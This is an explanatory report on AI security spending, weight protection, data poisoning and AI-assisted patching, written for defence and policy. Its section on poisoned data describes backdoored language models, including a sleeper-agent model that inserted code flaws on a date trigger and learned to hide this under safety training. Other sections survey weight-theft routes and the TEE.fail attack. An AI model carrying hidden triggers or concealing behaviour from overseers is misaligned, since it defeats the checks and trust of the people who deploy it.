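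AISI would spend £100 million a year if its new money lasted three years from April 2027. If NIST spends $55 million on AI, their combined annual budget would be about $190 million, or $1 for every $3,900 of the companies' capital spending. A much more generous count would treat all of Britain's new security money as spent in one year, and add AISI's existing budget and NIST's cybersecurity research. The public total would still be only slightly above 0.1% of the companies' capital spending.

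The comparison shows that governments could afford to spend far more, but not how much more they should spend. A data centre may run for many years and do things unrelated to frontier AI, such as storing companies' files. Some of its chips may run safety experiments. The public figure leaves out what AI companies and foundations spend on safety, and the private one leaves out the salaries of people who develop the models.

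Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of chips, but a small team might find a good method for detecting a hidden instruction. That method could cost very little and still be worth billions if it protected every data centre. If no such method exists, security funders couldn't create one even by matching what AI companies spend.

### What does an extra dollar buy?

The first dollars usually buy the most because a funder can start with the best researchers and the most promising questions. A funder with a larger budget also has to support less promising work. In Gan's model, half of what safety researchers learn needs no dedicated compute, and the other half rises with the square root of the share of compute devoted to safety. Doubling that share from 5% to 10% makes learning only about a fifth faster, and nearly tripling it to 14.8% makes learning 36% faster.

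The effect is easy to see when customers give up more and more services to fund safety, starting from a 75% chance of catastrophe and using the best front-loaded policy that Gan found at each level:

| Services customers give up | Chance of catastrophe | Reduction per additional 1% of services |
|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51% | 2.1 percentage points |
| 34.5% | 36% | 0.7 percentage points |
| 69.1% | 30% | 0.2 percentage points |

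The first step adds about twelve times as much safety per unit of lost service as the last, so an average of past results would overstate the benefit of the next increase.

A shortage of researchers can make returns fall even faster. Stephen McAleese, who has surveyed the field, estimated in 2025 that roughly 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety worldwide. At $600,000 a position, the $300 billion a year in Jones's lower figure would pay for 500,000 researchers. If funders doubled their budgets overnight and found only 20% more qualified people, the cost per researcher would rise by two-thirds. Some of the extra money would go to higher salaries for existing work, though higher pay would also attract more people over several years.

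The shortage of alignment researchers matters less for some kinds of spending, such as backup systems for hospitals or government stockpiles of protective equipment. AI agents can also now do some well-defined safety research, so funders may be able to get results by buying compute. But people still have to choose the questions and check the answers, and those with the judgement to do so are among the hardest to hire.

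Nobody has measured how much catastrophic risk an extra dollar removes. Jones assumes a value for the effectiveness of mitigation, and Gan derives one from a judgement about a pause. The target of a third of the budget isn't based on an estimate of what the money would achieve, though it may still be sensible. Research on laws has the same gap. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) describes the effectiveness of such measures as uncertain and uses a Delphi study, which gathers expert opinion over several rounds. Its 24 American experts could say which measures looked most promising, but their opinions can't replace data on what a measure prevents.

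Researchers could measure some of the smaller effects of security spending. If a government can't equip every hospital with a new security tool at once, it could choose the first hospitals by lottery and compare how many attacks succeed at those hospitals and at the rest. That would give a cost per attack prevented. Estimating how much the tool reduces the risk of a catastrophe would still require judgement, because the worst attacks may use methods the tool hasn't been tested against.

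Even imperfect evidence can be worth a lot before a large commitment. Suppose a $10 billion programme has a 10% chance of removing a twentieth of a 1% risk of losing $100 trillion, and otherwise does nothing. Its average benefit is $5 billion, so the government shouldn't fund it. But if a $100 million pilot could reliably show whether the programme works, the government would go ahead only in the 10% of cases where the benefit is $50 billion. The average gain would be $3.9 billion after paying for the pilot.

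## How are AI models protected from theft and tampering?

Leading AI companies probably protect their models well enough to stop most criminals, but not a determined intelligence service. Gekker and colleagues estimate that companies will need at least five years and government help to defend against one. Defences against tampering are weaker still, because nobody has a reliable way to check whether a large model contains a hidden trigger.

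### Where attackers can get in

A developer can encrypt the weights in storage, so a stolen disk is useless without the key. But a server has to decrypt them to run the model, and someone who controls the server may then be able to copy them from its memory. A popular model runs on thousands of chips in several data centres, some of which belong to cloud companies, so many decrypted copies exist at once. Other copies may be in less secure places. The May 2025 talk *Security* said that AI companies sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops.

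Attackers may find it easier to exploit employees' access. An intruder with an engineer's password has the same access as that engineer, and a spy can apply for a job. Gekker and colleagues describe North Korean operatives who used stolen identities to get IT jobs at American companies, and a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China.

Attackers can also gain access through suppliers. In April 2026, unauthorised users reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. Using a model without permission is less serious than stealing its weights, because the developer can still cut off access. A chip or software supplier could also build a weakness into a product before the developer receives it.

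Training code takes up far less space than the weights, so a thief can send it out more easily. Much of the training data comes from public websites, where a saboteur can plant false material without breaking into anything.

Knowledge of how to build a better model is the hardest thing to guard. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to steal such knowledge and notes that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough. RAND's earlier work on model weights found 38 ways to steal them, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*.

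### RAND's five security levels

In 2024, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues introduced the scale that most of the field now uses. Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker that a developer's defences could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
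| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading intelligence services, in a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A company's security level depends on its least protected route to the model weights. A company whose encryption could withstand an intelligence service may not even reach SL3 if a contractor's account can download the weights.

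*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. Gekker and colleagues seem slightly less confident. They write that companies could reach SL3 within about a year and SL4 within two or three.

Companies describe their security in their own terms. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 developers and finds that protecting model weights is a common commitment. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 standard, which aimed to stop most attackers but not the most sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the 2026 version of Anthropic's policy also covers insider threats and recommends SL4 for the industry.

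Outsiders can't easily verify any of this. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* leaves out some details to avoid helping attackers, which is sensible but means readers have to trust the company. Even the companies may not know how they would fare against the best attackers. They can hire red teams, specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses, but Gekker and colleagues say no commercial team can fully imitate an SL5 attacker.

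Several groups are preparing for SL5. The SL5 Task Force is developing a technical roadmap with more than 50 participants, including AI companies, chip suppliers and national security officials, according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. A first SL5 standard, explained in a publication by the research training programme MATS, adds requirements to existing NIST controls and draws on the rules for rooms where officials handle secrets. It starts with what takes years to arrange, such as buildings and hardware. Its developers are also prototyping mock data centres and hope to chart a path to SL5 by 2028, according to a separate MATS profile. Gekker and colleagues think a company would need longer to achieve SL5, although building a working prototype would be a much smaller step than moving a company's main operations into such a facility.

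### Limiting access and output

The cheapest defence is to keep fewer copies of the weights and let fewer people reach them. A developer can require two people to approve any export and give each employee access only to what a task needs. These measures stop a thief who has compromised one account, but not two colluding employees or an attacker who controls the system that checks the approvals. The main drawback is that researchers have to wait for permission to do things they used to do freely.

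Because model weights are so large, developers can also slow theft by limiting outgoing traffic. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, has a terabyte of weights. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, a thief could copy them in about 13 minutes. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to one megabyte a second, copying takes more than 11 days, which gives the security team time to notice. The limit barely affects customers, because a megabyte holds well over 100,000 words of text.

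Companies can set such limits now, and Anthropic included them in its 2025 protections. But the limits don't stop someone from walking out with a disk or sending a small file of training code, and they don't prevent distillation, which needs only the model's answers. According to eSecurity Planet, American agencies say that copiers have targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok this way. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that copiers also study how a model reasons, so a developer can make distillation harder by showing customers only the final answer.

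### Confidential computing

Confidential computing protects the weights while a server is using them. The processor contains an enclave, an isolated area that even the server's operating system can't read. It works like this:

1. The processor loads the approved software into the enclave and computes a short fingerprint of it.
2. It signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. This step is called attestation.
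3. The developer's key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the approved version.
4. If both are correct, the key server sends the key that decrypts the weights.
5. The processor decrypts the weights inside the enclave and encrypts protected data again before writing it to ordinary memory.

Confidential computing releases the key that decrypts a model's weights only if the software's fingerprint matches that of the approved version. If a cloud employee changes the software to copy the weights, the fingerprint changes and the key is withheld. A developer can therefore run its model on another company's computers without trusting that company's staff. Confidential computing does not protect against a flaw in the approved software, because the fingerprint would still match.

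Confidential computing is vulnerable to attackers with physical access to the machine. In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, in which a device costing less than $1,000, placed between a processor and its memory, could extract attestation keys from Intel and AMD systems. An attacker with such a key can make a compromised server look genuine, so confidential computing still requires physical security.

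Major cloud companies and chipmakers already sell confidential computing. In a 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's H100 chips, it usually slowed language models by less than 7%, and it hardly slowed the largest ones. The engineering difficulty may be a bigger drawback than the lost speed, because staff can't look inside an enclave to diagnose a fault. Gekker and colleagues also note that different manufacturers' attestations have no common format, and that most current work protects models while they run, leaving training less protected.

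### A tamper-resistant module for the weights

An ordinary processor has to run many kinds of software, and each kind gives attackers something to exploit. Gekker and colleagues propose a secure weight module, a sealed device with no operating system that holds a model's weights and can do only the calculations needed to run the model. Banks already use simpler devices of this kind to guard cryptographic keys.

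Inside the module, the weights would sit in memory that the chip can write only once. Fixed circuits would carry them to the calculating units but not out of the module. If someone opened the case, sensors would make the device erase its secrets. This design would protect the weights even from someone who controlled every other computer in the building.

Such a module still has to give answers, which an attacker could use for distillation. Developers would also have to load new weights and repair faults without creating another way in. Gekker and colleagues suggest that the module should slow a model by less than 10%, which is a design target, not a measured result.

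No complete module exists. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates of 18 months to four years for the casing alone, and expect the full device to take several years. A chip that can run only one family of models may also become obsolete soon after its release, since developers often change their model designs.

### Proving that a system is secure

Testing can find flaws but can't show that none remain. In formal verification, engineers state exactly what a system must never do, then use a computer to check a mathematical proof that its code never does it. For example, they might prove that no program on a server can send out more than one megabyte a second. Then neither an attacker who took over a program on that server nor a misbehaving AI agent could exceed the limit by exploiting a flaw in the verified code.

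The proof covers only what the engineers wrote down. If they forgot about a maintenance cable, or if the chip doesn't behave as they assumed, the weights could still leak. A program could also send out something small and valuable, such as a password, without exceeding the limit.

Verification has taken a lot of labour. The best-known example is seL4, the core of a secure operating system, whose proof took around 20 person-years for about 8,700 lines of code. Gekker and colleagues expect AI coding agents to greatly reduce this work. Engineers can already verify small, critical components, but a data centre has far too many parts to verify them all, so they have to choose the few that the weights must pass through.

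### Poisoned data and hidden triggers

The defences described so far do little against sabotage through the training data, because the developer itself brings in the harmful material. In data poisoning, an attacker adds examples that teach the model something false or dangerous. The attacker may also plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave when it encounters a trigger (an unusual word or image) and act normally otherwise. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger, so the model can pass them.

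An attacker may need very little material to poison a model. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 documents were enough to plant a trigger that made models produce gibberish, in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, this was only about 0.00016% of the training text. The result undermined the common assumption that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, which would have made larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. The experiment didn't show that harmful behaviour would be as easy to plant.

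Hidden behaviour can also survive attempts to remove it. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained a model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Further safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. In some cases, training against examples of the behaviour taught the model to hide it better.

DARPA's GARD programme, which ran from about 2020 to 2024, worked mainly on models that recognise images, sounds and video. Its teams developed attacks and defences on a shared testing platform called Armory. In research that GARD helped fund, Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi designed an image classifier that could guarantee its answer even if an attacker changed any one five-by-five-pixel patch. The guarantee held for about 58% of small test images, compared with the classifier's accuracy of about 84% without an attack. The programme's tools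 are still useful, but a guarantee about one small patch is of little use for a chatbot, because an attacker can rewrite the whole input.

IARPA's TrojAI programme, which began at about the same time, tried to detect triggers in finished models. In each round, NIST prepared a large set of models and planted triggers in about half. Teams then submitted programs that estimated how likely each model was to contain one. Some programs looked for unusual patterns in the weights, while others searched for the trigger by looking for a small change to the input that altered many answers in the same way.

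Detectors did best when they could learn from clean and poisoned examples of the same kind of model. That is a serious limitation for frontier models, because nobody can train hundreds of them for comparison. Searching for triggers is also much harder in language models, because almost any phrase could be a trigger.

Even a good detector would raise many false alarms outside a competition. Suppose one in 1,000 models contains a trigger, and a detector flags 90% of those models and 5% of clean ones. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag about 50 clean ones and probably the one with the trigger, so around 98% of its alarms would be false. A developer could still use it to choose which models to examine more closely.

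DARPA's newer programme, SABER, tests complete military systems that use AI, such as drones and ground vehicles. Its red teams combine poisoned data and deceptive inputs with cyberattacks and electronic interference. This is more realistic than testing a model alone, since a jammed sensor might make a deceptive image more effective. DARPA has publicly said much more about the programme's methods than about how often its attacks succeed.

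### What experts would fund first

*AI Security Priorities*, the July 2026 agenda by Gekker and colleagues, tried to rank AI security projects. They interviewed five of the 30 experts they had invited and drew up a list of 60 ideas. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society then added to the list and scored each project for importance at a workshop. Seven others estimated how much effort each project would need, and researchers counted how many groups were already working on it.

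The formula for cost-effectiveness was

importance ÷ (effort × (existing projects + 1)).

Importance could range from −10 to 100. A project with an importance of 40 and an effort of 4 scores 10 when nobody else is doing it and 1 when nine other groups are.

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft and sabotage | 46.9 | 0.18 |
| Confidential computing | 42.7 | 0.02 |
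| Public-private partnerships | 38.5 | 0.17 |
| Ways to audit AI companies and systems | 36.8 | 1.74 |
| Secure weight module | 35.5 | 0.03 |
| Formal verification | 35.2 | 0.03 |
| Standards for elite red teams | 18.0 | 1.27 |
| Online library of security guidance | 8.8 | 2.29 |

The online library was the most cost-effective project because it was cheap and few people had built one, though the experts thought it far less important than protecting model weights. Confidential computing is difficult, and many companies already work on it.

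A funder shouldn't simply follow the second list. Gekker and colleagues divide a project's value equally among everyone working on it, so they assume that another group adds less when the field is crowded. This is reasonable for online libraries, but a secure data centre needs many groups to supply different parts, and the last missing part may be worth more than the first. A small foundation might do well to fund the library, while a government with billions to spend could work on the weight module.

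The exact order of the projects doesn't mean much either. Gekker and colleagues converted the experts' ratings so that a 5 counted as 100 points and a 4 as 10. If all 14 experts rated a project, changing one rating from 4 to 5 would raise its average by more than six points. Two such changes would bring the tenth-ranked project level with the third.

Some of the agenda's backers disclose that they would profit from it. Two authors co-founded and own shares in Irregular, which sells red-teaming and audits to AI companies and governments. A third co-founded Watertight AI, which sells tools for monitoring AI agents. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and workshop. RAND asked independent reviewers to check whether these interests had influenced the methods or recommendations. The conflict matters most for audits and red-teaming, which scored well on cost-effectiveness,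 and less for the weight module, since neither company's disclosed business is making chips.

### Who should pay for SL5?

Gekker and colleagues argue that companies can reach SL4 with their own money but will need public help for SL5, partly because of the same spillover problem that affects other safety research. They also point out that SL5 requires some things a company can't buy, such as its own counterintelligence service or a protected government site to build on.

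One proposal is to start with the US Department of Energy, whose laboratories already guard nuclear materials. The government could provide secure buildings and intelligence about attackers, and companies could supply the models and engineers. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme with the same goal.

The weakness of the case for government funding is that the AI companies are rich and would benefit too. A government that paid for everything would be subsidising protection they might have bought anyway. It could instead ask them to share the cost, or make SL5 a condition of running the most dangerous models. IAPS's *After Mythos* recommends starting with a small pilot to find out whether advanced security is feasible for running models and what it costs, which would be sensible before anyone commits billions.

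### If open-weight models soon catch up

One objection to protecting closed models from theft is that a thief may gain little by stealing a model that an open-weight one will soon match. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives this objection some support. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got as far as a closed model from nearly seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

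These tests were limited because the simulated network had nobody defending it and AISI didn't try to get the best possible performance from the open models. But Lyptus Research found a similar lag of 5.7 months on offensive hacking, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

A lag of a few months can still matter when models improve quickly. Lyptus also found that the length of hacking task that models can complete, measured by how long a human would need, has been doubling every 5.7 months. An open model can therefore handle tasks only about half as long. If the length doubled every three months instead, the same lag would limit an open model to tasks just over a quarter as long.

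Open models may also take longer to match a sudden jump by closed models. CAISI (2026), the American testing centre under its earlier name, worked with AISI to test Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026. They asked it to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. It never gained full control of the target, while the best closed models did in 20 cases on average. However, Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying.

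Better weight security also helps preserve the lag between closed and open models. AISI compares models by their release dates, but a thief could steal a model before its release and publish it the next day. A state that stole every new model would stay at the frontier instead of always being some months behind while it waited for open models. Once built, an SL5 facility would protect each new lead in turn, which answers the complaint that it takes five years to build and protects a lead of only a few months.

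*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) explains why protecting AI models can only delay the spread of their capabilities. Once a developer has demonstrated a capability, the cost of reproducing it falls, and more groups are willing to pay it. Suppose a capability costs $80 million to reproduce and the cost halves every year. A group willing to spend $10 million can afford it in three years. A control that doubles the cost delays the group by one year, however strictly the government enforces it.

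Sytsma therefore recommends using the delay to build defences and to control whatever else an attacker needs besides the model. The delay is worthwhile if hospitals repair their software during those months, but otherwise the same attack becomes possible half a year later.

The objection is also weak against work on tampering. A bank that relies on a closed model needs to know that nobody has planted a trigger in it, even if an equally capable open model is free to download. This work matters for open models too, because thousands of companies may build products on the same poisoned weights.

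## Can AI help defenders find and fix software flaws first?

AI helps defenders find flaws and write patches much faster than before, but a patch protects only the systems it is installed on. In late 2026, installing patches was the slowest step for many organisations, and attackers with AI tools mostly got in through weaknesses that defenders already knew how to fix.

### The race between repair and attack

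Someone who finds a flaw in good faith usually reports it privately to the software's maintainers, the people who look after its code. The maintainers confirm the flaw, then write, test and release a fix, called a patch. Everyone who runs the software then has to install the patch. Meanwhile, attackers may be looking for the same flaw. Releasing the patch helps them, because the changed code shows where the old version was weak.

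Suppose a researcher reports a flaw in software that a hospital uses. With invented but plausible times, AI might change the race like this:

| Stage | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming the flaw | 5 days | Under an hour |
| Writing and testing a patch | 10 days | 1 day |
| Review and release by the maintainers | 15 days | 15 days |
| Installation at the hospital | 60 days | 60 days |
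| Total | 90 days | 76 days |

AI cuts the technical work from 15 days to about one, but the hospital is safe only 16% sooner. If attackers also use AI, and need three days instead of 30 to exploit a flaw after its patch comes out, the hospital is exposed for 57 days instead of 30. It is worse off even though the patch arrived two weeks earlier, because the hospital still takes just as long to install it.

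Finding a flaw first is most valuable if an attacker would otherwise have found the same one. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 secretly held flaws and estimated that outsiders discovered only about 5.7% of such a stockpile within a year. At that rate, fixing any one flaw rarely stops an attack. Attackers and defenders may find the same flaws more often now, since they often use similar AI models, which may detect similar flaws. If so, early repairs have become more useful.

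AI can also add new flaws. Gekker and colleagues warn that AI-generated code may spread vulnerable software at scale, and the experts they consulted ranked research on generating secure code fifth in importance. When a coding tool avoids a flaw, nobody has to find it, write a patch for it or install that patch later.

### How an automated system handles one flaw

Imagine a program that displays photographs. A programmer reserved enough memory for a caption of 100 characters but forgot to check the caption's length, so a longer one spills into neighbouring memory. This might crash the program or let an attacker take control of it. An automated repair system would typically deal with the flaw in five steps:

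1. A language model reads the code and marks places where the program handles outside data. A fuzzer, which is software that runs a program on huge numbers of altered files, concentrates on those places.
2. One of the files crashes the program. The system runs the same file on a special copy of the program that records which memory it misused. The file now proves that the flaw is real.
3. A language model receives the crash record and the surrounding code, and writes a patch that checks the caption's length.
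4. The system rebuilds the program, tries the file again and runs the project's ordinary tests. If the program still crashes, or now rejects every caption, the model has to try again.
5. The maintainers receive the proof and the patch, and decide whether to accept them.

The proof in the second step saves maintainers a lot of time, because language models can write convincing reports about flaws that don't exist. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws in January 2026 after receiving too many poor AI-written reports.

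Tests can miss a bad patch if nobody wrote a test for the feature it breaks, so maintainers still need to read the code. Some flaws are also hard to confirm automatically. Crashes are easy to detect, but a website can show one customer's records to another without crashing. To confirm that kind of flaw, the system needs information about who is allowed to see which records.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

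The best public test of AI systems that find and fix software flaws is the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health research. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source software (code that anyone can read and reuse) and asked teams to build systems to find and patch them. *SoK* (2026), a systematic study of the competition, calls the final the largest evaluation of autonomous vulnerability analysis.

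Trail of Bits (2025), a security company that came second, explains that teams earned points for finding a flaw, proving it existed and patching it correctly, with more points for speed and accuracy. The rules prohibited human help. Cybersecurity Dive reports that 42 teams competed in the semifinal and seven reached the final.

DARPA (2024) put the total prize money at $29.5 million. Small businesses received $7 million to help them enter, the seven finalists shared $14 million after the semifinal, and the top three teams won $8.5 million in the final. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won the $4 million first prize.

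The systems improved greatly within a year, as DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) shows:

| Result | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

Some accounts of the final give lower success rates, 77% and 61%, because DARPA at first counted 70 planted flaws and later corrected the total to 63. Teams took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch.

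The 18 real flaws are more interesting than the planted ones because nobody had put them there for the systems to find. The teams wrote patches for 11 of them, all in Java programs. They patched none of the six in C, an older language in which memory mistakes are common, though maintainers had already found and fixed one of those six. DARPA's count of 11 includes every patch the teams provided, whether or not maintainers accepted it.

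DARPA's best-known cost figure is about $152 per task. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a successful task could be a proof, a patch, an assessment of a bug report or a set of these that belonged together. In the final, the seven teams spent $359,000 on computing and language models and patched 43 planted flaws, which is about $8,300 per flaw, or 55 times the cost per task. The gap exists partly because several teams solved the same problems, so one system working alone would be cheaper. Even $8,300 may be a good price for repairing a serious flaw, but neither figure includes the cost of building the systems.

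### What happened to the tools after the final

All seven teams agreed to publish their systems as open-source software, and four did so on the day of the final. DARPA and ARPA-H then offered another $1.4 million to teams that used the systems on important real software. Each team could earn up to $200,000, with a limit of $10,000 per project to encourage work on many projects. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities by the time the programme ended in March 2026.

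The published systems were hard for others to use because each depended on the competition's cloud set-up, which no longer existed. Members of Team Atlanta built a framework called OSS-CRS that lets people run the systems on their own computers. When they moved the winning system onto it, they found ten previously unknown bugs in eight open-source projects. Getting the systems adopted therefore required more than publishing their code, but the prizes had mostly rewarded performance during the competition.

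### The company programmes

AI companies have since run much larger searches. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing to give defenders early use of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. It gave access to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. It also said that over 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched.

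That was at launch, when maintainers had had little time. A well-staffed organisation could fix flaws quickly. Later in April, Mozilla released a version of its Firefox browser with fixes for 271 flaws that the model had helped it find. Most users didn't have to do anything, because browsers usually update themselves.

Google's Big Sleep is an AI agent that searches for unknown software flaws. In July 2025, Google said that Big Sleep had found a flaw that attackers knew about and were preparing to use in SQLite, a database program built into many apps. The maintainers fixed it before the attack. This is unusually good evidence that an AI system helped defenders act first, because real attackers were already planning to use the flaw.

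Google's CodeMender focuses on fixing flaws. It tests whether its patches change anything they shouldn't, and Google's researchers review each patch before sending it to the maintainers. In October 2025, Google reported that open-source projects had received 72 of CodeMender's fixes over six months.

OpenAI introduced an agent called Aardvark to invited testers in October 2025. It later became Codex Security and opened to more customers. A separate program, Trusted Access for Cyber, lets people who prove their identity use OpenAI's models for security work with fewer refusals. Vetted defenders can apply for more permissive models.

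| Programme | Who could use it | What the company reported |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Selected organisations | Thousands of serious flaws; over 99% unpatched in April 2026 |
| Big Sleep | Google's own researchers | One flaw fixed before a planned attack; 20 more flaws reported by August 2025 |
| CodeMender | Google's own researchers at first | 72 fixes in six months |
| Codex Security | Invited testers, then more customers | Contributed to over 3,000 fixes of serious flaws by April 2026 |

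These numbers don't show which programme works best. OpenAI's "contributed to" could mean anything from finding a flaw to writing its patch, and companies have an interest in reporting large totals for products they sell. CodeMender's 72 fixes may have taken more work per flaw than thousands of unconfirmed reports did.

Restricting access to a model gives defenders a head start, but leaves out small projects that nobody thought to invite. The head start helps only if defenders install fixes before open-weight models catch up, which may take just a few months. Glasswing offered 25 times as much in model credits as in cash. Credits will produce more reports of flaws, but a volunteer maintainer may need money or another programmer to deal with those reports.

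### What the British programmes are meant to do

Britain's National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre will use AI to search for vulnerabilities in the wider economy as well as critical infrastructure, building on existing projects at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The government has already tried AI on its own networks. Officials planned one test, Project DROMOS, as a four-week pilot, then expanded it to live government systems, where it found "hundreds of potential security issues, including critical vulnerabilities", according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

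Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in October that AI had uncovered 500 new flaws in some public-sector systems, as Stan (2026) reports in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*. Chichester, an NCSC official, told Expert Insights that the government was finding flaws that would once have taken weeks or months to find. Narayan's figure and the DROMOS total both count flaws found, not flaws fixed. If the NERV Centre finds a weakness at a private water company, the company will still have to repair it.

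The National Cyber Shield is a planned network of AI agents. The NCSC will supply the platform and threat information, and security companies and open-source developers will build agents that work inside organisations across the country. In the first phase, the agents will mainly detect and block attacks. HM Treasury is also considering a regulatory sandbox, in which organisations could try such agents under supervision. Stan notes that the government hasn't said when it will deploy the agents or how far they may act without human approval.

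David Chismon of the NCSC has explained why it is difficult to decide how much freedom to give these agents. An attacker's AI gets a clear signal when it succeeds, because a break-in either works or doesn't, while a defender's AI often can't tell whether it has prevented anything. The defender's AI also acts on systems in use, so a mistaken change can shut down the business it was protecting. In September, Chismon wrote that agentic defence wasn't ready to rely on (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

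Chismon recommends starting with low-risk tasks, such as summarising threat reports for human analysts. Before automating anything riskier, an organisation should consider how many systems the action would affect, how serious its effects could be, how critical those systems are, and whether the result is predictable and reversible. Blocking one suspicious laptop for ten minutes is low-risk on all five counts, while rewriting the access rules for a power station's network is high-risk on most of them.

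### Who was winning by late 2026?

For several months, defenders seemed to be keeping up. Software companies released record numbers of patches in 2026. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in early November that the Linux kernel (the core of an operating system that runs most web servers) had received fixes for more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in the previous month. At that point experts hadn't seen a matching rise in exploitation.

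Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers combining automated hacking tools with cheap open models or resold access to commercial ones. They worked faster, searched more thoroughly and paid less for each attempt. But the NCSC said none of the weaknesses were new and good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

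The rise is hard to measure from this account because the NCSC gave no count of attacks. It said current tools are easy to detect, so defenders may be noticing a larger share of AI-assisted attacks than of careful human ones. They may miss more AI-assisted attacks if future tools become stealthier.

Attackers also exploit new weaknesses. Expert Insights reports that Google disrupted the first campaign to use an exploit developed with AI for a zero-day, a flaw the software's maintainers didn't yet know about. If such attacks become common, finding new flaws before attackers do will matter more than it did in autumn 2026.

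Most of the evidence so far suggests that the main problem is getting patches installed. According to the NCSC's annual review, even state-linked hackers often used flaws that already had patches. Horne blamed organisations that kept unsupported systems running or delayed upgrades to save money. In an earlier assessment, the NCSC predicted that AI would increase attacks on systems without the latest security fixes.

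Installing patches quickly has its own dangers. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA) within a week. The Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), reported that there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to urgent patching of flaws that AI had found. This case supports Chismon's warning that a defensive change can cause the disruption it was meant to prevent, though one case doesn't show that fast patching does more harm than good.

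The slowest step in fixing a flaw depends on the kind of software. Browsers and phones can update themselves, so the slowest step is writing and testing the patch. A small open-source project may depend on one volunteer who can't review 50 reports in a week. In a hospital or factory, staff may need to take equipment offline to patch it and check that it still works with everything connected to it. Some old equipment no longer gets patches, so the owner has to isolate or replace it.

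This affects how funders should divide their money. Suppose AI finds 100 flaws a month in a group of hospitals, and their staff can safely install 40 repairs. A better tool that finds 200 won't protect the hospitals much more, except by helping staff choose the 40 most dangerous flaws to repair. Paying for test systems, automatic backups and more technicians could let them install more than 40. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC now advises organisations to patch within hours and to connect fewer systems to the internet. Connecting fewer systems reduces the number of urgent patches they need.

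The NCSC still expects defenders to keep a "structural advantage", because they own their systems and can change them. This is compatible with Chismon's view that attackers will benefit more in the short term, because owners can remove a weakness permanently but have to find the money and people to do it.

### The December 2026 cryptography disclosure

In early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found flaws in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Cryptography keeps messages secret and lets computers check whom they are communicating with. The flaws affect governments and companies, and because they are in the underlying mathematics, no single maintainer can remove them by correcting a programming mistake.

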